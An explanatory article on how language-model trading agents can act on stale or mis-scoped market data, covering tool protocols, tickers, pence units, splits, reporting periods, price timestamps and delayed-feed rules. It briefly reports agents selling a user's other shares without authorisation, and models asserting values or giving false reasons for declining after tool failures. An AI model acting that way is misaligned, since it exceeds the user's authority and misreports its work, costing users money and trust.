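# Language-model agents and financial data: the risks of acting on stale or mis-scoped market data

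## How an agent gets and uses market data

A language model by itself produces text from what it learned in training, so it has no access to current share prices. Developers therefore connect the model to financial data services, from which it can fetch prices, company filings and interest rates. Some also connect it to a broker so that it can buy and sell. In September 2026 the US broker Robinhood began offering such systems to all of its roughly 29 million customers, as Roberts reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (2026). A request for data can succeed technically but return a figure that is hours old or belongs to another company, and the system may then spend money based on that figure.

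### Agents, tools and traces

An *agent* is a language model that chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as calling data services or placing orders. The model decides what to do next after each result, rather than following a sequence written in advance. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, emphasizes autonomy in its definition of an AI agent as something that completes tasks on a user's behalf.

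Each action is a *tool call*, in which the agent sends one structured request with named arguments to outside software and gets a response. Most tools use an API (application programming interface), a defined way for one program to request data or actions from another. A price API might accept a ticker, the short code a share trades under, and return a number.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting models to tools, so one data service can serve many different agents. In the July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026), a program called a server publishes a list of its tools, each with a name, a description and a schema that formally specifies the arguments the tool accepts. The model picks a tool and fills in the arguments, and the server returns content and a true-or-false flag, `isError`. *TraderBench* (2026), a test of trading agents, connects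 its agents to six such servers, which cover company filings, market prices, code execution, options pricing, simulated trading and risk measurement.

The standard lists as errors unknown tools, malformed requests, server and API failures, invalid inputs (such as a date in the wrong format) and breaches of the service's business rules. A well-formed price that is a day old fits none of these categories unless the server's developer has chosen to treat it as a breach. In the standard's worked example, a request for the current weather in New York returns 72°F and partly cloudy, with `isError` set to false and no time of observation. The standard lets servers attach a modification time to what they return but doesn't require it. Servers may also publish a schema for their output, which lets the receiving program confirm that the temperature is a number but not that it is current.

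A *trace* is the ordered record of an agent's tool calls, with their arguments, outputs and errors. It is the main evidence of why the agent acted as it did.

### Prices and orders

A share has several prices at once. The *bid* is the highest price any buyer is offering, the *ask* is the lowest price any seller will accept, and the *spread* is the gap between them. The *last trade* is the price of the most recent deal, which may be a fraction of a second old for a heavily traded share and hours old for a rarely traded one. The *closing price* is the price at the end of the regular trading day, which in the United States runs from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m. New York time. A *data feed* is a continuous stream of these prices from an exchange or a reseller.

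Orders come in two basic kinds. A *market order* tells the broker to buy or sell at once at the best price available. A *limit order* sets the worst price the customer will accept, and it may never execute if the market price stays worse than that. A market order to buy normally executes near the ask, so the ask is the relevant price for a buyer, and the last trade price can be misleading. Even a fresh quote doesn't guarantee the price. The SEC, the US markets regulator, warns in *Understanding Order Types* that the price paid often differs from the "real time" quote.

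### One request: $200 of Ford shares

Roberts gives "Buy $200 of Ford stock" as an example of an instruction that Robinhood's agents can carry out. Robinhood's help page for people who connect their own agent, *Trading with your agent*, lists ten tools, which are enough to trace the request from start to finish. The prices below are invented.

The agent receives a five-word request and must assume several things the user has not stated: that "Ford" means the carmaker Ford Motor Company, that the user wants the US shares, that the purchase should happen now, and that $200 is a ceiling (or perhaps only a rough target).

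**Ticker lookup.** A search tool turns all or part of a company's name into a ticker. Ford Motor's is F. An agent that skips the search and guesses from the name would try FORD. Forward Industries (2025), a company that holds the crypto-asset Solana, traded as FORD until it switched to FWDI in November 2025. Before then, the guess would have returned a valid price for the wrong company's shares. After the lookup, the agent has only the ticker and must assume that it matches what the user meant. A second tool checks whether the broker can trade the share and whether it sells fractions of one, but a wrong ticker can also pass that check.

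The quote tool returns current prices along with the previous day's close. For one share, it might return a bid of $12.48, an ask of $12.50, a last trade of $12.49 and a previous close of $12.00. The agent has to use the right one of these four prices. It must also assume that the first three are current and will not have changed when it places the order.

**Calculation.** The agent divides $200 by the ask and gets exactly 16 shares. (Some brokers accept an order in dollars and do this division themselves.) Had the agent used the previous close, it would have gotten 16.67 shares, which cost about $208 at the ask. The division is correct in both cases, so checking the arithmetic would not catch the use of the wrong price.

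**Approval.** Another tool simulates the order and returns any warnings. The user may then be asked to approve the order. Robinhood turns approvals on by default for the agents it hosts, according to its *Put institutional power to work*, but a customer who connects an outside agent can instruct it to trade without asking. Users will catch some mistakes more easily than others. Someone who wanted Ford and sees "Forward Industries" will probably stop, but hardly anyone knows Ford's price well enough to notice a quote that is fifty cents off. The price can also change while the user decides, so the agent has to assume that approval at one price also covers the new one.

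**Order.** The agent sends the order and receives an acknowledgement, which only means that the broker has accepted it. To learn whether the purchase went through and at what price, the agent must call another tool to check the order's status. A market order sent after the market closes waits for the next opening. The price then may be far from the previous close, according to Charles Schwab's *3 Order Types*.

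### Three failures

Now change one detail. The agent takes its price from a separate data service, which returns a single number without a time, and the service has kept that number since the evening before. The trace would look like this, again with invented outputs:

| Step | Tool | Arguments | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | search | Ford | F, Ford Motor Company | none |
| 2 | get price (outside service) | F | $12.00 | none |
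| 3 | review order | buy 16.67 F at market | no warnings | none |
| 4 | place order | buy 16.67 F at market | accepted | none |
| 5 | order status | order number | bought at $12.50, total $208 | none |

This first failure is *stale data*, meaning data that were once correct but are too old for how they are being used. Age alone does not make data stale, since yesterday's close is the right figure for a question about yesterday. A reader of the table could suspect that the price in step 2 was old only from the bill at the end. The harm also depends on the order type. With a limit of $12.00, the agent would have bought nothing, and the user might have waited all day for the order to fill when the price had already risen above the limit.

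The second failure is *mis-scoped data*, which is correct data about the wrong instrument, venue, unit, period, market or country. For example, an agent might receive the price of Forward Industries instead of Ford's. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) gives an example from outside finance, in which an agent asks which shop had the highest revenue and receives the correct amount, $450,000, attached to the wrong shop. Checking that the amount is reasonable would not catch this error, so the agent needs evidence that the amount belongs to the named shop.

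Both failures occur in working software. *FinVeriQA* (2026) describes a research agent for financial questions whose MCP server and supporting code passed all 98 automated tests. Testing also revealed that the system reused memory from one ticker to the next and stored a "latest" company filing indefinitely. The developers fixed the memory problem, but the filing problem was still open when they published.

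In the third failure, the agent takes *an action beyond what the user asked for*. Suppose the account holds only $150 in cash, and the agent sells some of the user's other shares to raise the remaining $50. Its data may have been current and about the right company, but nobody authorised the sale. FINRA lists this among the risks of AI agents, which may exceed a user's "actual or intended scope and authority". One failure can also lead to another. The stale price in the table led to a $208 purchase when the user had said $200.

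*FinToolBench* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test of financial agents, bases its scoring on much the same division, under the names timeliness, domain alignment and intent restraint.

### Why a wrong figure from a tool misleads

Lu and colleagues argue that a wrong tool call can do more damage than a wrong answer from the model's own memory, because it can look grounded. A careful user will check a price that an agent gives without a source, but if the agent gives $12.00 and names a data provider, there seems to be nothing left to check. Their test does not measure this effect on people, but it has been measured in models.

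Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models a web search tool and rewrote the results to contain a plausible wrong answer, either a value that had once been true or one easily confused with the right one. For example, a model asked for the German chancellor would find Olaf Scholz, a former one. The models repeated the wrong value in their final answer 68.0% of the time, and 56.4% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without searching. Four stronger models adopted it about half the time. One of them, Claude Opus 4.8, was among the models that Robinhood's customers could choose for their agents in September. Adoption was highest for facts that change fast, which is a bad sign for prices, because the model has no useful memory of them to check the tool's result against.

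The authority of tools does not fully explain this. When Yang and colleagues gave six of the models the same false search content as a message from the user, the models adopted it about as often (77.4%) as when it came through the tool (75.4%). With calculations, however, the models accepted 40.2% of corrupted results from a code-running tool and only 1.8% of the same results from a user. So plausible text is enough to mislead a model about facts, and a tool adds to the effect mainly where the model could have worked out the answer itself. The models rarely warned the user either way. Across the search and calculation tests, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated a corrupted value included a warning.

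When a tool fails to return a usable value, the lack of an error message seems to matter most. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) made a model call a tool that never returned a usable value, and counted how often the model asserted a value anyway or gave a false reason for declining. Under their main prompt, this never happened when the tool reported an error. It happened 45.3% of the time when the tool reported success but blacked out the value, and 18.6% of the time when values were outdated or unavailable. Most of these figures come from one fairly small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the exact rates will not carry over to stronger agents, but the difference between reported errors and blacked-out values is so wide that it probably will.

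Agents that perform well on accurate data can still fail when the data is wrong. Tao and Yin ran three agent frameworks on 118 data-analysis tasks. The agents solved 92% to 99% of the tasks with accurate tools, but their success fell by 26 to 39 percentage points when the tools returned silent errors. Retrying helped when only the first response was wrong. Errors are harder to correct when a data service keeps serving the same old copy, because a repeated request returns the same number.

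Developers' instructions to agents often strengthen the reliance on tools. The trading agents in *LiveMACE* (2026) must never guess a price and must use their tools, and the market analyst in *MS-Eval* (2026) must assume that its tools work and report any that fail. Both rules are sensible, given that the alternative is a made-up price or an agent that tampers with its own software. But they deal with failures that produce an error message. (*LiveMACE* does add one check of another kind: the agent must confirm that the US market is open before it trades.)

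### Bad investments and deliberate attacks

Two other problems are easy to confuse with these failures. One is poor investment judgement. If the agent buys 16 Ford shares at $12.50, as asked, and they fall by a third the next month, the user has lost money even though the data were right. An agent that buys on a stale price has still failed, even if the shares then rise. Researchers test judgement separately. *CLQT* (2026), for instance, gives agents 19 tools for analysing and trading a portfolio and evaluates how they manage it. Robinhood's risk warning also covers the two problems in separate sentences, one on strategies that perform badly and the other on agents that act on incomplete or outdated information.

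Someone may also attack the agent deliberately, by falsifying the data or hiding instructions in a web page for the agent to follow. Tao and Yin corrupt tool outputs on purpose, but only to imitate ordinary errors, and they do not include planted instructions. Checking the time on a price will catch a service that returns an old price by mistake, but it offers less protection against an attack, because someone who can change the price can usually change the time as well.

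## Specify exactly which figure is wanted

The question "What is Glencore's share price?" has several correct answers. The mining company's shares trade in London, where the price is in pence, and in Johannesburg, where it is in South African cents. On either exchange, the price could be the last trade, a bid, an ask or a close, and a past price may or may not be adjusted for dividends paid since. An agent cannot recognise a wrong figure if it hasn't settled which one it needs.

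Six fields are usually enough to identify a figure:

| Field | Error if left open | Sign of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument and share class | The price of another company, or of another class of the same company's shares | The name or security code in the response differs from the one requested |
| Venue | A price or trading volume from another exchange | The exchange code differs or is missing, or the volume looks far too small |
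| Currency and unit | An amount wrong by an exchange rate, or by a factor of 100, 1,000 or a million | Price times number of shares doesn't match the company's market value |
| Observation period | A quarter's figure in place of a year's, or the wrong year | The end date of the period in the response isn't the expected one |
| Adjustment for splits and dividends | A false crash, or a past price at which nobody traded | A one-day jump by a simple ratio such as 2 or 10 |
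| Definition of the measure | A different quantity with the same name | Two good sources disagree by a small amount that doesn't go away |

The asset class (the kind of investment, such as shares or bonds) and the jurisdiction (the country whose rules apply) also matter, but mainly for choosing the tool and the rules. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a test based on US company filings, sorts wrong answers similarly, with separate categories for the wrong entity, measure, period and unit.

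Agents get these fields wrong far more often than they get the finance wrong. *FinDeepIndicator* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,350 questions that require a system to find data and calculate an indicator from them, such as a company's debts as a share of its assets. Most systems gave the right formula more than 70% of the time, but the best got only about 40% of final answers right. The researchers recorded the first error in each of 300 failures by three agents. Wrong or missing data accounted for 87.7%, including 10.2% for the wrong time window and 7.6% for a faulty unit conversion, while arithmetic accounted for under 3%. When the researchers supplied the formula and the data, accuracy on company and economic indicators generally rose above 80%. Newer models will score higher, but there is little reason to think that arithmetic has become the main problem.

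### Instrument, share class and venue

Names and tickers are weak identifiers, as the Ford example showed. The ISIN, a twelve-character code for one particular security, is stronger. But a share keeps its ISIN wherever it trades, so an agent also needs the market identifier code (MIC) to specify the exchange. The MIC for London's main market is XLON. The London Stock Exchange's *Issuer profile*, a guide to the exchange's web pages, lists both codes among the details shown for each security.

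Some share-class errors are obvious from the price. One class A share of Berkshire Hathaway converts into 1,500 class B shares, so an agent that confuses them will get the price wrong by a factor of roughly 1,500. Only one of Alphabet's two listed classes carries votes, but their prices usually stay close together, so the agent has to compare the shares' identifying codes to catch a mix-up.

Using data from the wrong venue tends to distort volume more than price, because traders quickly close large price gaps between exchanges. The London Stock Exchange's pages show a total market volume that includes trades made on other platforms and directly between dealers. An agent that mistook one exchange's volume for the whole market's would conclude that a share is harder to sell than it is.

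### Pence, pounds and other units

The London Stock Exchange quotes most shares in pence. Suppose a share trades at 250 pence, or £2.50, and a user asks the agent to invest £1,000. The agent should buy 1,000 ÷ 2.50 = 400 shares. An agent that reads 250 as pounds calculates 1,000 ÷ 250 = 4 shares, spends £10 and leaves £990 uninvested.

Now suppose the user already holds the 400 shares. The same agent values them at 400 × £250 = £100,000, when they are worth £1,000. This error can do more harm than the small order did. If the user has said that no holding may exceed a tenth of the portfolio, the agent will find this one far over the limit and may start selling it.

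Dividing every London price by 100 is unsafe. The data provider Twelve Data warns in its help page *Why are some securities quoted in smaller currency units?* that some funds on the London exchange trade in pounds or dollars. If a fund is priced at £2.50, an agent that divides by 100 reads the price as 2.5 pence and orders 40,000 units to spend £1,000. Those units would cost £100,000, so the user has to hope that the broker rejects the order for lack of cash.

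The provider addresses this by returning the currency with every figure. Its sample response for Glencore gives the currency as GBp, the exchange as LSE and the venue code as XLON. The lower-case p distinguishes pence from pounds (GBP), so a program that capitalises currency codes will erase the distinction. Some feeds use GBX for pence instead. Units can also vary within a page. According to a note on the London Stock Exchange's *Scheduled Maintenance* page, the total value of a trade priced in pence is shown in pounds.

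The currency field can be wrong. In *Finance::Quote sometimes returns stock prices in pence*, Holbrook (2025) reported that an accounting program's conversion from pence worked for most London shares but not for NatWest and one other. He suspected that Yahoo, the source of the prices, had labelled those two shares' prices as pounds. A feed may also switch units without warning. In *UK stock prices shows in GBP instead of GBX*, a user of another program found the insurer Aviva at 577.6 one day and 5.816 the next. These are individual complaints, but the problem is common enough that yfinance, a popular free library for downloading Yahoo's prices, includes a repair function for it. Its documentation, *Price Repair*, describes prices wrong by a factor of 100, either scattered through a series or in a solid block.

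An agent can easily detect a hundredfold jump in price if it has an earlier price to compare. On a first request it has none, but it can multiply the price by the number of shares in issue and compare the result with the company's market value, provided the service didn't calculate that value from the same faulty price.

Moonwell, an automated lending service for crypto-assets, suffered a costly unit error in February 2026. Its borrowers put up one crypto-asset as security for a loan in another, and the software lets outsiders seize the security when its price falls too far. Moonwell takes its prices from programs called oracles. One oracle priced cbETH, a token worth about 1.12 units of the crypto-asset ether. It should have multiplied that ratio by the dollar price of ether, but ForkLog, a crypto news site, reported that it passed on the ratio alone. The software therefore treated a token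 worth about $2,200 as worth $1.12.

Bots and people rushed to take advantage of the misconfiguration, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*. The $1.78 million in the title is the bad debt left with Moonwell. Borrowers lost more, about $2.68 million net across roughly 181 people, according to The Cryptonomist's *Moonwell recovery plan proposes $2.68M cbETH compensation and governance shake-up on Base* (2026). An AI tool helped write the faulty change. A security auditor first blamed the model, Claude Opus 4.6. He later conceded that senior developers could have made the same mistake and criticised the project's testing instead.

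No language-model agent chose those trades, so the case is evidence about automated action on a wrong unit rather than about agents. The ratio itself was accurate. Pausing lending after an apparent fall of 99.9% would have caught the error, as would comparing the new price with any public quote. A rule against implausible falls alone wouldn't have been enough for Moonwell, because an oracle error in November 2025 priced a single token far too high, at about 1.65 million ether, as the same site recorded in *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction*.

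### Splits and dividends

In a ten-for-one split, a company replaces each of its shares with ten new ones, each worth a tenth as much. Someone who held one share at $1,000 on Friday holds ten at $100 on Monday. Data services usually divide all the earlier prices by ten so that charts and calculations still make sense. Friday's close then becomes $100, which is the *adjusted* price. The $1,000 at which people traded on Friday is the *unadjusted* price.

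Either series works if the agent keeps to it and allows for the new number of shares. The trouble comes from a mixture. An agent that remembers Friday's $1,000 and fetches Monday's $100 calculates

(100 − 1,000) ÷ 1,000 = −90%.

The true change is zero, but an agent instructed to sell anything that falls by a fifth would sell the whole holding. The agent can also use the wrong number of shares. If its notes still show one share, it multiplies that by the new price and values the holding at $100 instead of $1,000.

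Such mixtures can arise even when the request is careful, because an agent may combine two services or reuse a price that it saved before the split. Yahoo sometimes fails to adjust its prices on the day of a split, according to *Price Repair*. The day's percentage change is also unreliable, because the London Stock Exchange leaves its calculation to the firms that distribute the data, and only some of them restate the previous close after a split. A fall to almost exactly a half, a fifth or a tenth of the previous price is the telltale sign, and an agent that sees one should look for a split announcement before it does anything else.

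Dividends create a smaller version of the same problem. When a share that closed at $50 goes ex-dividend for a $1 payment, meaning that new buyers will not receive it, the price tends to drop by about $1. A common adjustment multiplies every earlier price by 1 − 1/50 = 0.98, so the previous close becomes $49. Each adjustment is easy to miss, but they accumulate. If a share pays 3% a year, its adjusted price from ten years ago is about 26% lower than the price at which it traded.

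The right price series depends on the purpose. To measure what an investor earned with dividends reinvested, the agent needs prices adjusted for both splits and dividends. To find what someone paid on a given day, or whether a limit order would have executed, it needs the unadjusted price. The agent shouldn't leave this choice to the software's default. In February 2025 the user sanyearng (2025) reported, in *'Adj Close' dropped from .download in version 0.2.54*, that yfinance no longer returned a separate column of adjusted closes. The library had begun adjusting the main columns by default, so the same line of code fetched different numbers after an update. A request that specified the adjustment would have returned the same type of price before and after the change.

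### Periods and definitions

Revenue and profit are measured over a period, unlike a share price, which is recorded at a single moment, and companies start their fiscal years on different dates. In *FinRetrieval*, Kim and Huang (2026) asked agents 500 questions that each required a single number from the database of Daloopa, the company that employs both researchers. The best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, answered 90.8% correctly. Of its 46 errors, 29 came from confusion over periods.

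Many Japanese companies end their financial year in March. Daloopa labels a financial year by when it starts, so the twelve months to March 2023 appear as "2022FY". The agent assumed the label referred to when the year ends, requested "2023FY" and got a valid figure for the wrong year. On companies with a December year-end, where the two conventions agree, the agent scored 95.6% for US companies and 95.8% for foreign ones. For foreign companies with a March year-end it scored 64.7%, although on only 17 questions.

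A forecast involves two periods, the one in which the company issues it and the one it covers. In March 2021, the software company Domo forecast its revenue for the following quarter. When asked for the low end of that forecast, agents tended to look under the quarter it covered and find $60 million, which came from a later forecast. The correct answer, $56.5 million, was listed under the period in which Domo issued the forecast.

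Kim and Huang blame undocumented conventions rather than weak reasoning, and think clearer tool descriptions could remove nearly two-thirds of the remaining errors. They didn't test that remedy, but it would take little effort to try. A safer design would also return the first and last day of the period with each figure, since "April 1, 2022 to March 31, 2023" is unambiguous.

Errors caused by differing definitions are harder to notice. The "price" on the London exchange's pages can be the price of the last automatic trade, the latest auction price or the midpoint between the best bid and ask. The exchange defines "turnover" on those pages as the number of shares traded divided by the average number outstanding. Many other services use the word for the total value of trades, and in British company accounts it means revenue.

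Two parties can use the same term and the same accounts and still calculate different ratios. Return on equity is profit divided by the shareholders' stake in the company. If profit is £12 million and the stake grows from £100 million to £140 million over the year, the ratio is 10% on the average stake and 8.6% on the final one, and both look reasonable. Using a closing balance where the question needed an average was a typical formula error in *FinDeepIndicator*. An agent that reports a ratio should therefore give the formula too, or at least keep it in its trace.

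### Questions stored as programs

All of this can be written precisely enough for a computer to execute. *LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did so for a test of financial search agents in October 2026. Each question has a fixed text, a program that finds the answer and a rule for how closely a reply must match. The program calls a professional financial data service and picks one value from the response. It specifies the row (such as the latest, or the one that matches a given company code), the field, the number of decimals, the scale and the unit.

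The questions contain no calendar dates, only phrases such as "the most recent trading day". Every day a scheduled job moves each program's date window forward, reruns the program and saves the new answer, with no person or language model involved. *FinSearchComp* (Hu, Jiao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier test, has 635 expert-written questions, but scripts refresh the answers only in its time-sensitive part.

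The main LiveSearch test covered six models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored highest at 76.7%, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 76.2%. GPT-6 Astra scored 74.5%, and Kimi K3 was lowest at 70.9%. The agents could search the web but could not use the professional data service, which the researchers reserved for calculating the answers. The scores therefore measure how well agents do with the open web in place of such a service, and an agent with a good price feed would probably do better. In Kim and Huang's test, which used older models and different questions, agents scored 80% to 91% with direct access to the database and 20% to 71% with web search alone.

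Wang and colleagues tracked the answers to 109 questions from September 14 to 16, 2026, and 76 of them changed at least once. When the researchers submitted each day's answers as replies the following day, 66 of the 109 failed on September 15 and 68 failed on September 16, even with an allowance for rounding. These rates don't apply to financial questions in general, because the researchers chose questions whose answers they expected to change daily and dropped the types that every model had found easy. The answers to all 18 questions about US share prices and volumes changed, while interest rates barely moved.

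The refresh requires three separate dates:

- The *benchmark date* is the day on which the question counts as asked.
- The *requested cutoff* is the last day that the program asks the data service to cover.
- The *reported observation period* is the day or period that the service attaches to the value it returns.

The date of a request and the date of the correct figure often differ, and rightly so. For US shares, the benchmark date of Monday, September 14 had a cutoff of Friday, September 11, the last completed trading day. For one thinly traded Hong Kong share, the program requested data on September 16 up to that day and received a volume of 50,000 shares from September 15. A question about a Chinese deposit rate returned 1.30% on all three days, with an observation date of January 15, which was eight months old but still the latest available. An agent that accepted only figures dated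 the same day would have rejected a correct answer or, worse, searched for a wrong one.

The number of decimals can also matter. One Hong Kong share's opening price moved from 0.039 to 0.038 Hong Kong dollars, but the recorded answer stayed the same because both prices round to 0.04. At such a low price, rounding to two decimals hides a 2.6% move.

When agents failed, it was rarely for want of searching. They typically ran several searches and compared two or three pages. Wang and colleagues describe three kinds of mismatch between those pages and the question, without counting how often each occurred:

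- **Different methods.** Agents took adjusted prices for Hong Kong shares from sites that used another method of adjustment. One method leaves today's price alone and rescales the past, while another leaves the oldest price alone and rescales everything since, so they give different figures for the same day. Agents also estimated the value of a day's trading in US shares as volume times closing price, when the question wanted the reported total.
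- **A different "latest" session.** For a rarely traded Hong Kong share, the latest session in the test is the last day with any trades. Agents reported the latest calendar day on the web page, when nobody had traded.
- **Unverified secondary values.** Some agents took the yield on two-year Chinese government bonds from a site that collects figures from elsewhere, which gave 1.247%. The official figure was 1.2439%.

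The gap between the two yields would matter to few people outside bond trading. Using the wrong session is more serious, because an agent could report a volume of zero for a day the user didn't mean. In both cases, checking a second page helps only if that page uses the right definition. Two websites that copy the same supplier will agree even if neither gives the figure the user wanted.

A correct answer on one day is also weak evidence that an agent has understood the question. The researchers tracked 85 questions from September 14 to 16, and an agent running on DeepSeek V4 Pro got 57 right on each date. But 11 of its answers had changed from correct to wrong, and 11 from wrong to correct.

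### Asking the user or using a default

An agent shouldn't ask the user about things a tool can settle, such as whether a data service quotes Glencore in pence, which most people don't know. It should ask about what only the user knows, such as which of two holdings they want to sell, or whether "last year" means the calendar year or the company's financial year. Agents tend to ask too little about such points. In a test in *FINCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), they raised only 54–64% of the details that a simulated investor had left unstated.

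Asking the user which figure they want takes their time, and the price may move while the agent waits. A user who faces five questions before every purchase will also start to click through them without reading, including the important one.

As a rough test of whether to ask, the agent can weigh the inconvenience of a question against the expected loss from guessing, which is the chance of a wrong guess times the loss it would cause. Suppose the agent misjudges which listing a user wants once in 50 times, and undoing a £10,000 order costs £100. The expected loss is £2 per order, so a short question is probably worthwhile. If the user only wants to know how the share did today, a wrong guess just means a follow-up message, so the agent should answer without asking.

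This calculation assumes somebody notices the mistake. If nobody does, the loss can keep growing, so a default is safe only if the agent states it. "Glencore closed at 300p" is a weaker answer than "Glencore closed at 300 pence in London on Friday, December 4, not adjusted for dividends" (the price is invented). The longer version takes a few seconds to read and lets a user who meant Johannesburg object.

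Before placing an order, the agent should ask the user to clarify whenever two readings of the request would lead to different trades. If someone who owns both classes of Alphabet shares says "Sell half my Alphabet", no default is good enough. "Buy £1,000 of Glencore" may not need a question if the account can trade only in London, because it can't buy the other listing. The agent still has to show the listing, the currency and the number of shares before the user approves.

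Users can also set defaults in advance, for example that "price" means the last trade in London and "year" means the company's financial year. This removes most of the repeated questions. The agent should record in the trace, next to the tool call, which default it applied. It should not use a default chosen for reports when placing orders, because a person who likes to see closing prices in a weekly summary has not agreed to trade on them.

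## Work out how old a price is and how old it may be

Four times belong to every price an agent uses:

- The *observation time* is when the figure was true, such as the moment of a trade.
- The *publication time* is when the exchange or data service released it.
- The *fetch time* is when the agent's tool call returned it.
- The *action time* is when the agent answers the user or sends an order.

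The age that matters is the action time minus the observation time. Software often records only the fetch time, because that is the easiest one to get, and by that measure every price looks new when it arrives. Here is how age can build up in an invented example:

| Time | Event | Age of the price |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | A share trades at $50.00 | 0 |
| 10:00:05 | The exchange reports the trade | 5 seconds |
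| 10:15:05 | A free feed releases the price after a 15-minute delay, and a data service stores a copy | 15 minutes |
| 10:19 | The agent fetches the stored copy | 19 minutes |
| 10:20 | The agent asks the user to approve an order | 20 minutes |
| 10:31 | The user approves, and the agent sends the order | 31 minutes |

The trace shows that the agent fetched the price 12 minutes before the order. The price was actually 31 minutes old by the time of the order, even though every part of the chain worked as intended.

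The gap between a trade and its publication is usually small. The SEC (2015) describes an amendment that cut the deadline for reporting trades in Nasdaq-listed shares from 90 seconds to 10. The other gaps can be much longer. If an agent relies on a file of closing prices, Friday's close is still its newest price on Monday afternoon, almost three days later. Storing a copy can add a delay as long as the copy's time-to-live, which is the longest a service keeps it before getting a new one. If the data service keeps copies for five minutes and the agent's own software keeps them for ten, the two together can make a price 15 minutes older. The delay from an approval has no maximum unless the developer sets one.

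The agent needs the observation time along with the price, and that time needs a time zone, because 10:00 in London is usually 5:00 in New York. If the service doesn't supply the observation time, the developer can calculate an upper limit on the price's age by adding the feed's delay, the time-to-live of every cache and the time since the fetch. If any of these is unknown, the developer can't calculate the limit, and the agent shouldn't trade on the price.

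### What "current" means for each kind of data

Lu and colleagues label every tool in FinToolBench with one of five update frequencies: real-time, daily, as filed, periodic or static. Delayed feeds are common enough to need a row of their own:

| Kind | Examples | What "current" means | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Quotes, trades as they happen | The latest quote, seconds old at most | Taking this morning's last trade for the price now |
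| Delayed | Free share prices | The market as it stood 15 minutes ago | Calculating the size of an order from it |
| Daily | Closing prices, fund values | The last completed trading day | Using yesterday's close as today's price |
| As filed | Company filings and announcements | The newest filing, including corrections | Missing one that came out this morning |
| Periodic | Quarterly results, GDP | The latest period published, which may have ended months ago | Rejecting it because it looks old |
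| Static | Security codes, listing dates | The value in force now | Storing it forever |

The age of a filing or periodic figure matters less than whether a newer one exists. A company's quarterly revenue figure can be 80 days old and still current in the morning, then out of date by the afternoon because the company has released its next results. The next scheduled release is the natural freshness limit for such a figure. Filings can arrive at any time, so the agent has to check for new ones.

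Lu and colleagues argue that a daily snapshot doesn't answer a question about the "current" exchange rate. That standard is right for someone about to exchange money, but it is probably too strict for a tourist who wants to know roughly what dinner costs, as long as the agent gives the date of the rate.

A label of this kind describes how often a tool should update, so it doesn't give the age of a particular response. In FinToolBench, a small language model assigned the labels from each tool's name and description. The test also stores tool results, so a tool labeled real-time can return an old copy. The labels are useful for choosing a tool, but the agent still has to check the timestamp on each response.

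### What data sellers must disclose about delay

Delayed prices are common because real-time ones cost money. According to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1* (2026), the exchanges surveyed their data customers in 2025 and concluded that many were switching to delayed data to avoid fees, or to cheaper feeds that exchanges sell separately. Under the UTP Plan's *Data Policies* (2023), a real-time quote for a Nasdaq-listed share costs three-quarters of a cent when a person looks it up, and a firm that uses the real-time feed to generate orders automatically pays $3,500 a month. Someone building an agent at home will probably use delayed prices.

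Sellers of delayed US prices must label them as delayed. The UTP Plan governs data on Nasdaq-listed shares, and the CTA Plan's *Delayed Market Data (Network A and Network B) Policy* covers shares listed on the other exchanges. Both set the delay at 15 minutes. Under the CTA policy, every device that displays delayed prices must conspicuously state the delay. "Prices Delayed 15 Minutes" is enough, but "All Prices Delayed" is acceptable only alongside the time of the trade. The UTP policy requires a delay message at or near the top of a page, at least every 90 seconds on a ticker, and in automated voice announcements.

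These rules suit people who look at screens or listen to a recording. An agent usually gets its prices through an API, which the UTP policy classes as an "uncontrolled product" because the seller doesn't control how the data appear. The policy's section on delayed data requires sellers of controlled products to label the data. Another section requires a message on all delayed products, but it describes pages, tickers and voice announcements. So the same seller might label a price on its website and return it unlabeled through its API. A developer should look up the delay in the service's documentation and attach it to every price before passing the price to the model. A price labeled real-time may still be late, because under the CTA policy the exchanges don't guarantee the timeliness of any of their data.

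Exchanges have begun to write rules for AI, but these mostly cover who may use the data. A notice from Cboe (2026), a large US exchange group, applies its existing data policies to AI systems and adds detail on licences, access controls and audits, but doesn't mention delay labels. Since April 2026, firms that feed Cboe's data to language models may need a more expensive type of licence, according to PolicyRisk's *Cboe C2 Codifies Fees*. This gives them another reason to choose delayed prices.

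A separate US rule, Rule 603(c), deals with which exchanges a quote comes from. In the text published by FindLaw (2025), a broker that displays share prices where a customer can act on them must also provide a consolidated display "in an equivalent manner". According to FINRA's *Vendor Display Rule*, this means the best bid and best ask across all US exchanges, with their sizes and locations, plus the most recent reported trade. The rule protects customers from seeing only one exchange's price when another has a better one, but it sets no maximum age in seconds for the prices shown.

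Neither the SEC nor FINRA appears to have said publicly whether the rule covers a quote from an AI agent. The closest precedent involves human brokers. In 2015, an exchange group asked the SEC's staff to let brokers' representatives quote prices to customers from a feed that covered only the group's own four exchanges. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-52* (2015) recounts that the staff refused, even though the orders themselves would have used data from the whole market. The staff reasoned that customers could use the quote to judge the market or the quality of their trade.

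If a broker's own agent tells a customer "Ford is at $12.50" and offers to buy the stock, it is doing much the same thing as that representative, so the staff's reasoning would probably apply to it. The reasoning is less likely to apply to an outside agent that the customer connects, because the rule binds brokers, dealers and firms that process market data, and a customer's own software is not obviously any of these.

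Brokers also often show approximate prices from cheaper feeds on screens where the rule doesn't apply, according to *Vendor Display Rule*, a guide from the data seller Databento. An agent that reads a price from a broker's watchlist may therefore get a slightly different price from the one on the order screen.

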